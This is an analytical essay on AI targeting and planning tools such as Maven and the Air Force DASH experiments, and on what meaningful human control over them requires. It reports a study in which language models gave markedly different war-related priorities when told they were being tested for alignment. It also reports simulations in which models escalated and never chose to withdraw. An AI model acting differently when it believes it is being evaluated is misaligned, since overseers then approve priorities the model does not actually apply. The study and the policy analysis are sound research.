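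The 2024 figures are old for AI, and today's models are probably better. CSIS writes that "by all accounts" the system's performance has improved dramatically, but gives no new accuracy rate. According to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026), the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war with Iran. Until someone publishes newer tests, neither the 60 percent figure nor the claim of dramatic improvement is a good guide to how far a reviewer should trust a yellow outline.

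### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most quoted evidence for Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps practised finding, checking and attacking targets. With about 20 people in its targeting cell, the corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco says the older cell is widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history.

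Probasco based her study on interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and on a visit to one development exercise. The result therefore comes largely from people who built or used the system. The exercises, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, tested whether a small staff could run the process quickly, but not whether the staff would recognise a family in a house or an enemy feeding them false signals.

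Writers have also changed what the figure measures when repeating it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but Probasco, whom they cite, reports similar performance with a hundredth of the people.

The reduction in staff itself matters for human control. Many of the 2,000 presumably did work that software does better, such as copying coordinates from one system to another, but a smaller cell has fewer people who might raise doubts about a target. Army leaders hoped the system would eventually let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That is very little time to assess a building in a town, though it might be plenty for a tank in an open field.

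### Targets in the Iran war

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave this figure two days later in a briefing that the Department of War published as *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. The count is the military's own and excludes Israel's strikes. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System.

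A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but officers were not approving new ones at that rate. Caine said that the operation was the culmination of months, and in some cases years, of deliberate planning against "this particular target set", and that the strikes had hit hundreds of pre-planned targets. Staff could have done most of the checking for those long before the strikes began.

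AI may have helped choose the prepared targets. According to Responsible Statecraft, The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude, proposed "hundreds" of targets before the initial attack, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. It is unclear whether these are the targets Caine had in mind. If the report is right, though, the system was already shaping the list when reviewers had the most time to question it.

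Other targets emerged during the war. Manson told Bateman that many were probably moving and might not have been on any earlier list, and that Maven was "certainly part of" finding and striking them. US doctrine allows a shorter process for such dynamic targets, so they are a harder test of the authority to overrule than the first day's targets.

The published figures don't include how many of the targets staff had proposed before the campaign began. By April 8 the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. The tally, as Klare reports it, groups them by type, including more than 2,000 for command and control and 1,500 for air defence, but not by when staff proposed them. Excluding the first day, the average was roughly 325 a day, which fits CSIS's estimate, quoted by Pigman, of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled. The higher number of targets struck at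 the start is what one would expect from a list prepared in advance, though it also reflects the number of aircraft and missiles that US forces had assembled.

The later pace was also far below the 5,000 targets a day that Maven could reportedly process, so something other than the supply of proposals seems to have limited the number of strikes. The limit may have been munitions, aircraft, human review or a shortage of targets worth hitting, but it isn't known which. If it was human review, the commanders' authority had a real effect on how many strikes took place, but if it was munitions, the figures are little evidence of whether that authority mattered.

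Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said on March 11 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement that CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, quotes in full. He also said that AI tools could cut work from hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. Both statements can be true, but neither shows how long a human spent on a typical target.

### From experiment to permanent programme

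On March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record, a formally approved purchase with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Vision of Humanity dates that status to 2023, but Feinberg's memo is stronger evidence for the platform itself. The memo also moved Maven's oversight to the Pentagon's AI office within 30 days. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, for the 2027 budget year.

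Every US military service now uses Maven, and NATO bought its own version from Palantir in the spring of 2025, according to Kraus. CSIS put the number of users at more than 20,000 in May 2025, and a Pentagon official gave a total about five times as high in 2026. Palantir says the number has doubled every six months for more than two years.

Wide adoption suggests that armed forces, or at least their leaders, find the system useful, but it is weaker evidence that the system finds the right targets. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon still lacked a framework to guide its wider effort to connect sensors and commanders, had no concrete goals for measuring progress, and had limited awareness of the lessons from its own experiments. A permanent programme will also be harder to give up if later evidence counts against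 it, because staff who train on one platform gradually forget the older ways of doing the work.

### Ukraine and China

Ukraine uses its own systems, Delta, Kropyva and GIS Arta, which combine battlefield sensor data, let users search it, and provide algorithmic recommendations, according to Kahn and colleagues.

Ukraine has also received targets that Americans found with Maven. By May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly sending "points of interest", a phrase chosen to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. Each one could include a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. On some days the corps sent 70 of them, and on its busiest day 267. Manson says Ukrainians sometimes acted within seconds of an American finding something. The decision to fire formally belonged to Ukraine's army, which separated it from the recommendation more than is usual. But a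 Ukrainian officer who received only a location and a time would have had little to check them against, unless Ukraine had a drone nearby.

Much less is reliably known about China. When Manson asked a Chinese official about Beijing's plans for AI in war, the official replied, "It is very difficult to know what's in the mind of your enemy." A US defence intelligence official quoted by SpaceNews said that China's military wants AI to "prosecute large numbers of targets swiftly and at scale", and sees a race to be the first to turn AI into a weapon. This is a rival's account of what China wants, and the Pentagon has budgets to defend. It does not show whether a Chinese counterpart to Maven is in service, or how much authority a Chinese commander would have to reject its advice.

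## How current systems recommend weapons and courses of action

Once staff have a list of targets, someone has to choose a weapon for each one and fit the attacks into a plan. Software has helped choose weapons for decades, using a method simple enough to write on one line. Tools that draft whole plans are much newer. Some use language models, which makes it harder to find out why they recommend one plan over another.

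### The weapon-target assignment problem

The textbook version of the first job is the weapon-target assignment problem. An attacker can use it to share out missiles among enemy targets, and a defender can use it to share out interceptors among incoming missiles. According to *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), the founding work minimised the value of the enemy targets that were likely to survive, and a later version counted the value of the places under protection. In the defensive case, the software looks for the assignment that makes this sum as small as possible:

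$$\min_{x}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i \prod_{j=1}^{M} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

There are $N$ incoming threats and $M$ weapons, and each weapon goes to exactly one threat. $V_i$ is the value of whatever threat $i$ will destroy if it gets through. $p_{ij}$ is the probability that weapon $j$ stops threat $i$, so $1-p_{ij}$ is the probability that it fails. $x_{ij}$ is 1 if weapon $j$ goes to threat $i$ and 0 otherwise. The product of $(1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$ over all weapons is the probability that threat $i$ survives every shot at it, since weapons assigned elsewhere contribute a factor of 1. Multiplying that probability by $V_i$ gives the expected loss from threat $i$.

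Suppose a defender has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of success. One missile is heading for a runway, which the staff value at 10, and another for a power station, which they value at 6. With two interceptors on the first missile and one on the second, the expected loss is 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3, or 2.7. The reverse leaves 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 3.54. The software therefore recommends two for the runway. If somebody raises the value of the power station to 12, the recommendation flips:

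| Interceptors defending the runway | Interceptors defending the power station | Expected loss if the power station is worth 6 | Expected loss if it is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6.27 | 12.27 |
| 2 | 1 | **2.70** | 4.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.54 | **4.08** |
| 0 | 3 | 10.16 | 10.32 |

The missiles, interceptors and odds are the same in both columns. The commander sees the advice and can overrule it, but whoever set the values determined what the software recommends. That may have been the commander, or a planner who filled in a table months earlier. The values need not be exact, since the software gives the same advice for any power-station value between about 0.9 and 10. Near 10, however, a small change in someone's opinion of the station's value can reverse the advice.

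The probabilities are estimates too. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) places the assignment after two other steps, in which software judges how dangerous each approaching object is and selects which ones to engage. If the first step misclassifies an object, the formula uses the wrong value for it. Multiplying the failure rates also assumes that the shots are independent. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) states this assumption explicitly for weapons fired in a volley. If a decoy fools the radar that guides all three interceptors, the chance that two of them miss is closer to 0.3 than to 0.09.

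The basic formula also uses every weapon. In the example, the third interceptor reduces the expected loss by 2.1 points, from 4.8 to 2.7. A commander who expects another attack tonight might think an interceptor in reserve is worth more than that. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models* describes versions that subtract the cost of the weapons, which makes this trade-off visible but requires someone to also set those costs.

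The best assignment also depends on whether the defender has time for a second shot. In the static version of the problem, the defender assigns all weapons at once, while in the dynamic version the defender can shoot, look at the result and shoot again. If there is time, the defender can first fire one interceptor at each missile and keep the third for a missile that gets past, which reduces the expected loss from 2.7 to about 1.8.

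A person can check every assignment of three interceptors on paper, but 20 interceptors and 10 missiles allow 10²⁰ assignments. Assigning interceptors to missiles is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Pytlak and colleagues report that solving the original formula for 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes. Newer methods can handle more than 10,000 weapons and targets. They treat each possible set of weapons against one target as a package, start with a few packages, and add only those that would improve the total. For the dynamic version of the problem, Pytlak and colleagues plan several stages ahead and recalculate as new threats appear.

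At that scale, a commander can still reject a single pairing, but moving one interceptor leaves a gap somewhere else. The practical way to find that gap is to rerun the software with the same values and probabilities.

### The Air Force's experiments

The best public evidence on how such tools work when crews use them comes from the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), a US Air Force programme that supplies networks, software and applications for command and control (Host, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, 2026). ABMS staff have divided command and control into 52 decisions so that developers can write a small program for one decision at a time, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making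 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* describes the goal as an AI staff officer that drafts and recommends, while a human commander gives the orders.

Since April 2025 the ABMS team has tested these programs in two-week events called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and a team of Air Force coders build tools during each event. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, try the tools in a simulation. Nearly all the published figures come from Air Force officials, who want the programme to succeed, although a DefenseScoop reporter watched part of the second round.

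The task in DASH 1 was to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable towards an object in the battle, such as striking or resupplying it. Four companies and the Air Force coders took part, with American and Canadian battle managers. The crews first worked through a scenario without the new tools, then similar scenarios with them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". The crews had already practised once when they got the tools, which may explain a little of the gain but surely not all of it. The account does not give the number of participants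 or the times in minutes.

DASH 2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Six companies and the Air Force team first watched crews work unaided. They then built tools that gave battle managers a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons, and tested the tools in 45-minute simulations. The final demonstrations compared crews with and without the software on speed, quantity and quality.

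The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that AI tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the ABMS team, said people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates a 400-fold difference in speed from those numbers. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the ABMS team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster, and one battle manager remembered the unaided process taking about ten minutes. These figures can't all measure the same thing, and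 none of the accounts explains how officials counted.

Quality is harder to compare because officials said only that the software made errors at about the human rate, without giving a percentage for the human crews. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and a single fix to its algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. If a tool with 70 percent validity produced 6,000 options, 1,800 of them would be invalid. The published results don't separate the top recommendations from the rest, so they don't show whether the invalid ones were at the bottom of the ranking, where they might matter little.

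Claude said that some of the plans were not completely viable. In *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave The War Zone the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for cloudy weather. The tool may have done the formula's arithmetic correctly but used a $p_{ij}$ for a clear day. A mistake like this looks reasonable on a screen, and a reviewer has to know both the weapon and the weather to notice it.

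Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle-management programmes, wants to keep the tools' tasks narrow at first. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators then still have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like. That is sensible, but DASH 2 showed the limits of relying on operators' intuition. The simulation included Navy ships, Army missile-defence batteries, satellites and cyber weapons, and one battle manager, Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He welcomed the software because it suggested options he would not have thought of, but he would also find those options the hardest to check.

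### Better plans than the humans, with caveats

In DASH 3, in September 2025, seven teams built tools to draft courses of action for American, Canadian and British operators. A plan for a bomber might need a route, refuelling, surveillance, jamming and attacks on air defences, all at the right times. Ohlund said that the tools produced such plans in under a minute and were up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), another official account, reports that the humans typically took about 19 minutes and that evaluators judged 48 percent of their options viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 percent for the best tool. It gives no scores for the other six tools.

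In a later interview, Ohlund explained why the humans did so badly. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, the organisers deliberately gave them problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of how well each missile and jammer worked, and people forgot or misremembered what the documents said. They also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. The company with the best tool had meanwhile cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use.

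Given these caveats, 48 percent is a poor estimate of what an experienced staff can do with familiar equipment. The software's result still has some value, because people in a real war would also face unfamiliar problems and have too much to read. But none of the tools was ready for operational use, and drafting a course of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

The simulation could not fully model weather, so organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 percent result therefore doesn't show that developers had solved the kind of problem that led to an infrared weapon being recommended under clouds two months earlier.

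In May 2026, the Air Force held a larger event, called MASH, that connected the three functions from the earlier rounds. One program listed possible actions and passed them to a second, which matched weapons to them, and then a third added the supporting forces. Different companies had built the parts. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. His account covers only one crew. Analysis of the data was still under way when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), and he did not say what share of the plans were valid.

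A validity score would be especially useful for a chain like this, because errors can accumulate. If each of three programs is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three are right only 73 percent of the time. Ohlund described the aim as a "menu of decisions" for the right commander, prepared by computers that have considered every possible effect. The menu would leave out anything the first program had discarded.

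In another DASH round, in July 2026, a Space Force officer led a joint crew, and the rules of engagement changed during play. Ohlund said the round focused on game theory and on ambiguous problems without a perfect answer. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software measured each trial in real time, but gives none of the measurements.

### Whether anyone caught the bad plans

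All these rounds took place in simulations, usually with data that people had prepared and checked. A real enemy would try to corrupt the tools' data with decoys, jamming and false radio traffic. Storing every page of the briefing was an advantage for a program in Las Vegas, but such a program would also store a false report. None of the published accounts describes a test in which the tools received deliberately false information.

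None of the accounts gives the number of bad recommendations that the battle managers rejected, which is a more important omission for the authority to overrule. The DASH 3 scores compare plans made by people with plans made by software, but an armed force would use the plans that people approve after seeing the software's proposals. Those plans could be better or worse than either kind.

The crews that scored 48 percent struggled for reasons such as unfamiliar weapons, forgotten data and time pressure, which would also make it hard to spot a flaw in someone else's plan. Checking a plan may be easier than writing one, though, so they could still have been good reviewers. If 97 percent of plans are valid and errors are independent, about a quarter of ten-plan lists would contain at least one bad plan.

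Official accounts treat growing trust as a sign of success. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools more after seeing outputs that were about "80% solutions". She called them a starting point, which suggests she was still editing them. To show whether her trust was justified, the Air Force would have to report how it differed between good plans and bad ones.

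### How language models draft plans

Reports on DASH seldom say what kind of AI each company used. Research shows more clearly how a language model can draft a plan. A program gives the model a written description of the mission, the available forces, the enemy and the terrain. The model then writes a plan word by word. Other software can turn the text into movements on a map or orders in a simulation. If the commander objects that the plan puts too many units on one bridge, a staff officer can type in the objection and get a new version.

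An early example, *COA-GPT* (2024), drafted plans within seconds and revised them after a commander's feedback. Its developers compared it with an expert human and programs trained by trial and error in a militarised version of the computer game StarCraft II, and found that it generated sound plans faster. A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it can show whether a plan works against a simulated opponent, but it is a less useful test of how a plan treats things the game doesn't score.

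Unlike weapon-target assignment, a model's advice does not come with a table of values that a commander who wants to overrule it could look up and correct. A plan that sends most air defences to the runway still implies that the runway matters more than the power station, but nobody entered a 10 for the runway and a 6 for the power station. Researchers have to infer the model's priorities from its answers.

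### What language models advise in simulated crises

Most of this research concerns national leaders facing war, sometimes nuclear war, so it is only a loose guide to how a model would plan an air strike. In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five were prone to sudden escalation, though those models are several generations old. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted the design to study legal risk and harm to civilians.

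Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a different form of the exercise with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. No model chose to give way or withdraw, even when it was losing, though the models sometimes reduced the violence. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 percent of those with a time limit, while Claude's win rate fell from 100 percent to 33 percent. Battle management often involves deadlines, so a model's behaviour in tests without time limits may be a poor guide to its advice in combat.

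In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named state. This is closer to an adviser's role than Payne's games, in which the models made the decisions themselves. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and each model answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Seven of the eight models recommended these options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that some differences between states may be strategically appropriate, and the benchmark has no correct answers to grade against.

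The disagreement between runs is a practical problem whichever answer is right. A commander who asks once sees a single recommendation with a tidy rationale and cannot tell that another run might have recommended something else. The staff could ask several times to see how stable the advice is, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

Users can also make the advice less escalatory and more consistent. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model, Mistral-7B. When they lowered its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, from 1 to 0.01, the average escalation score fell by 48 percent. In a separate test, they told the model to think about de-escalation before acting, and the score fell by 57 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models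 in national security are premature. Their results show that the tendency to escalate is not fixed. But the added instruction was under 50 words in a prompt of about 1,800, so whoever writes the prompt can greatly influence advice that a commander may see only in its final form. The game also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so less escalation did not necessarily mean better advice.

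Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, comes closest to recovering the missing table of values. He asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenario varied five factors, each set to low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. He compared ratings across the 32 combinations to estimate how much weight each factor carried. The probability of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models.

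He then reran the scenarios with one extra opening sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness fell from about 21 to 7, and it fell in all 20 models. Civilian victims became the most important factor for 12 of them. On average, this was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The evidence that they gave more weight to civilian victims was weak.

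An armed force that openly tests a model before buying it could approve one set of priorities and then receive advice based on another, though Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. Asking the model to explain itself may not reveal the change, because earlier research, he notes, found that models' explanations can omit the cues that affected their answers. In the runway example, by contrast, anyone with access to the settings could find the 12.

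## What an overrule needs before it gives control

A commander can reject a plan that a model recommends even without being able to find out why the model recommends it. People who study military AI disagree about how much control this right gives the commander. Some think it is enough to put the commander in control. Others think it must meet a higher standard, and a third group thinks the advice can weaken a commander's judgment before the commander decides whether to reject it.

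### The view that authority is enough

Commanders have never been able to check everything their staffs tell them. A general who approves an attack on a bridge relies on a specialist's damage estimate and an analyst's reading of a photograph, but is still considered to be in command. On this view, an AI recommendation is more staff work, and whoever may accept or reject it has control.

The Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity* argues that because the US Army keeps a human in the loop whenever it uses autonomous systems, "the commander's decision is his or her own". It also acknowledges that commanders with less time feel pressure to decide before they understand the output. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* accepts that requiring a person to authorise each attack provides enough control. Its only objection is that this requirement wastes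 the speed of an autonomous weapon. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) finds that Army commanders' existing practices, such as setting objectives, restrictions and rules of engagement, give them "acceptable, albeit not absolute" control.

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that in many situations forces may lawfully use even weapons that select targets without direct human input, if the forces follow targeting steps like NATO's and people decide when and how to use the weapons. If good procedure can make it lawful to use a weapon that fires by itself, it should more easily do the same for software that only advises.

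This position keeps responsibility clear and doesn't require commanders to understand neural networks. But it describes only what a commander is allowed to do, and one who approves every recommendation unread has the same authority as one who checks them all.

### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 helped to popularise the demand for "meaningful" human control, which was meant to exclude cases where a person's involvement is only a formality. Governments and campaigners quickly took up the phrase, but *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* says that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice".

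In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory. They began with the debate on free will, in which philosophers ask when people control their actions well enough to be responsible for them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had answered that the process behind a decision must respond to reasons. A person with agoraphobia who sees someone in danger outside, but cannot leave the house to help, knows the reason to act but fails to respond to it. Fischer and Ravizza also required the process to be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine, its screens and its operators as one decision process, and adapt both requirements to it.

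They call the first condition tracking. The whole process must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Their test, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the process would still respond correctly if those reasons or facts were different. Suppose a commander uses software to find out whether children are near a target. The software tracks that fact if it would report children when they are there and not when they are absent, across the conditions in which people will use it. One correct answer doesn't establish this. In one of their examples, a program distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs without a mistake, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

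The process must also adapt when a commander changes their mind. If they decide that a bridge must survive because refugees need it, the recommendations should no longer include plans that destroy it.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can justly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Because no one person meets both requirements, the weapon is outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it.

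Tracing also creates a duty before the fighting starts. A pilot should find out before take-off whether the cockpit's automatic systems will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency, and the designers should make it possible for her to find out. A commander who adopts a targeting system would likewise have to ask in advance whether reviewers will be able to reject its proposals.

Under the theory, a person need not approve each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but they doubt that existing procedures guarantee it, because a commander may be unable to judge a complex weapon even under a strict duty to do so. Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it and is to blame.

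Much remains for others to settle, including whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. In *Trust in AI*, Balis and O'Neill (2022) consider the demand for meaningful human control inadequate because more oversight of the technology will not prevent its misuse. They would rather change training, headquarters and command culture. Their proposal has something in common with tracing, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want training that leaves commanders able to judge a system and aware that they are accountable for it.

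### The view that advice can displace judgment

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, focuses on agency, the capacity to make choices and act. She argues that when people work with AI, agency arises from the interaction, so it can't be understood by studying the person and the machine separately. How much agency the person has depends on how the two work together, and it can be very little. A person added at the end of the process may be "ornamental", there to reassure but with no effect on the decision. That person may still take the blame when something goes wrong, a position that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, makes the general point more mildly, writing that human agency "is not displaced,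 but it is conditioned."

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, set a standard for decision-support systems under which the human should be a fail-safe who catches errors the system cannot catch itself. To do this, the person must be able to assess whether the system has perceived the world correctly, form a considered judgment of its recommendation, estimate the real effects of acting on it, and filter the advice. If working conditions make this impossible, having a person sign off on every strike does not meet the standard.

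This view explains how control can fail even when everyone has followed the rules. But if influence alone removed control, no commander with a staff would have control, because every adviser influences the person who takes the advice. The disagreement is therefore about how closely the software resembles a staff officer.

### The comparison with a staff officer

People are opaque too. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) describes an experiment in which students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a detergent brand. They attributed their choice to the box or their mothers' habits, and never mentioned the words. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs, and the researcher sometimes handed them the wrong picture. They noticed the swap only a quarter of the time.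 Otherwise, they readily explained why they had chosen a woman they had rejected.

An officer's reasons for suspecting a warehouse may be just as unreliable. Kovite also recalls that in 2011 American soldiers in Afghanistan called in an air attack on girls cutting grass with sickles, whom they mistook for men building a fighting position. The soldiers had come under attack in that area every day of the previous week, which probably affected what they saw.

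Rejecting software because it cannot fully explain its advice would therefore be unfair. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that users mainly need to predict when a system will fail, and compares teams of people and AI with teams of soldiers and animals. By training with a dog, a handler can learn when not to trust it, even though the dog can't give its reasons.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Balis and O'Neill note that trust between people usually assumes goodwill as well as competence, and they have to drop the assumption of goodwill to speak of trusting AI at all. An officer, unlike an AI system, can lose a career for inventing evidence. A commander can also sense when an officer is tired or frightened, whereas AI systems sometimes make perceptual errors that no person would make, which are harder to anticipate.

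Scale matters as well, because software can propose thousands of targets in a day, whereas an officer can prepare only so many and will bring the doubtful ones to the commander's attention. Using the same model in ten headquarters can also lead all ten to make the same mistake, where ten officers would make partly different ones.

A commander can question an officer, who may say "I don't know", telephone the unit that sent the report and come back with a different answer. Bode lists the inability to say "I don't know" as a trait of machines. Language models can now give that answer, and software agents can search for more evidence, so this difference is shrinking. But a model's second answer, however fluent, helps check the first only if it draws on new information rather than the same database entry.

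Experience is also a weaker guide for some kinds of advice. If software identifies a tank, an analyst can check the image. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, points out that nobody can check a plan this way beforehand, and that even the result may not show whether the plan was good. The best available plan may still fail, and one based on a chance pattern in the data may succeed. This is true of human plans too, but a commander can usually follow a colleague's reasoning. An article in War on the Rocks calls strategically creative AI systems "alien oracles" and warns that the more creative their strategies are, the harder they are to understand.

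The comparison shows that a commander can reasonably act on advice without understanding all of it, but it doesn't show that years of judging people prepare him or her to judge software.

### Four conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the operators as part of the system, so one practical test of tracking is whether the reviewer would reject this recommendation if it were wrong. Suppose the database lists a clinic as a missile depot. The reviewer can save the clinic only if she has time to look, can see something that contradicts the entry, and feels able to refuse. To do more than stop the attack, she also has to know what else her forces could do. An overrule therefore needs time, independent information, knowledge of the options left out, and freedom to refuse.

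Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between inherent and induced shortages of time. A shortage is inherent when missiles are already in the air. It is induced when superiors expect people to keep up with the software, as Israeli officers reportedly did in Gaza. An armed force can't do much about an inherent shortage, but it creates the induced kind itself. Faster software may not help, because checking its output also takes time. In missile warning, the checks could use up all the minutes the software saves.

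Extra time does little to help a reviewer who shares the system's mistaken assumption. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl gives the example of software that flags people as threats based on how they walk. It may flag a civilian with a disability, and a reviewer who also finds the walk suspicious will agree no matter how much time she has.

That is why independent information matters. Michael Santoro, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues against relying on last-minute overrides at all. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and a soldier sees a white van. Developers could in principle build any systematic cues the soldier uses, such as the van's route and timing, into a model. Without such cues, the soldier is guessing under stress. Santoro wants people to exercise control mainly when they design the system and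 set its limits, and then to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong.

His conclusion depends on the reviewer having "no more information than the system itself possesses". A reviewer who can telephone the hospital, or look at a photograph from this morning that the system never received, has more, so his argument also supports giving reviewers separate sources. Reviewers would also need those sources to watch for a system-wide fault, since they may find nothing unusual in the system's output alone.

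A system's explanation of its own advice is not a separate source of information. Wood describes an image classifier that produced two heat maps for a picture of a dog, each marking the areas that supported a particular label. The map for "Siberian husky" looked remarkably like the map for "transverse flute". A reviewer who saw only the husky map would probably have found it convincing.

Seeing the options left out matters because people tend to treat what is in front of them as all there is, a habit the psychologist Daniel Kahneman documented. INSS's *Losing the Loop* reports that early decision-support systems in intelligence and surveillance narrowed the choices people perceived before human review began. Doctors voiced a similar complaint about clinical software in an interview study titled *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*.

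Nobody could read every discarded plan, but the reviewer needs to know which kinds of option the software removed and why. If somebody set a four-hour deadline, for example, the software might have dropped a plan to wait six hours for the street to empty. A commander who never learns this can still refuse the strike, but may not realise that waiting was possible.

Freedom to refuse depends on who gets blamed for what. Amoroso and colleagues note that a reviewer who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong can expect personal blame, while one who goes along with a bad recommendation can blame the AI. A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let $p$ be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong, $A$ the penalty she expects for approving a wrong one, and $R$ the penalty for rejecting a right one. Rejection is safer for her personally when

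$$pA > (1-p)R, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{R}{A+R}.$$

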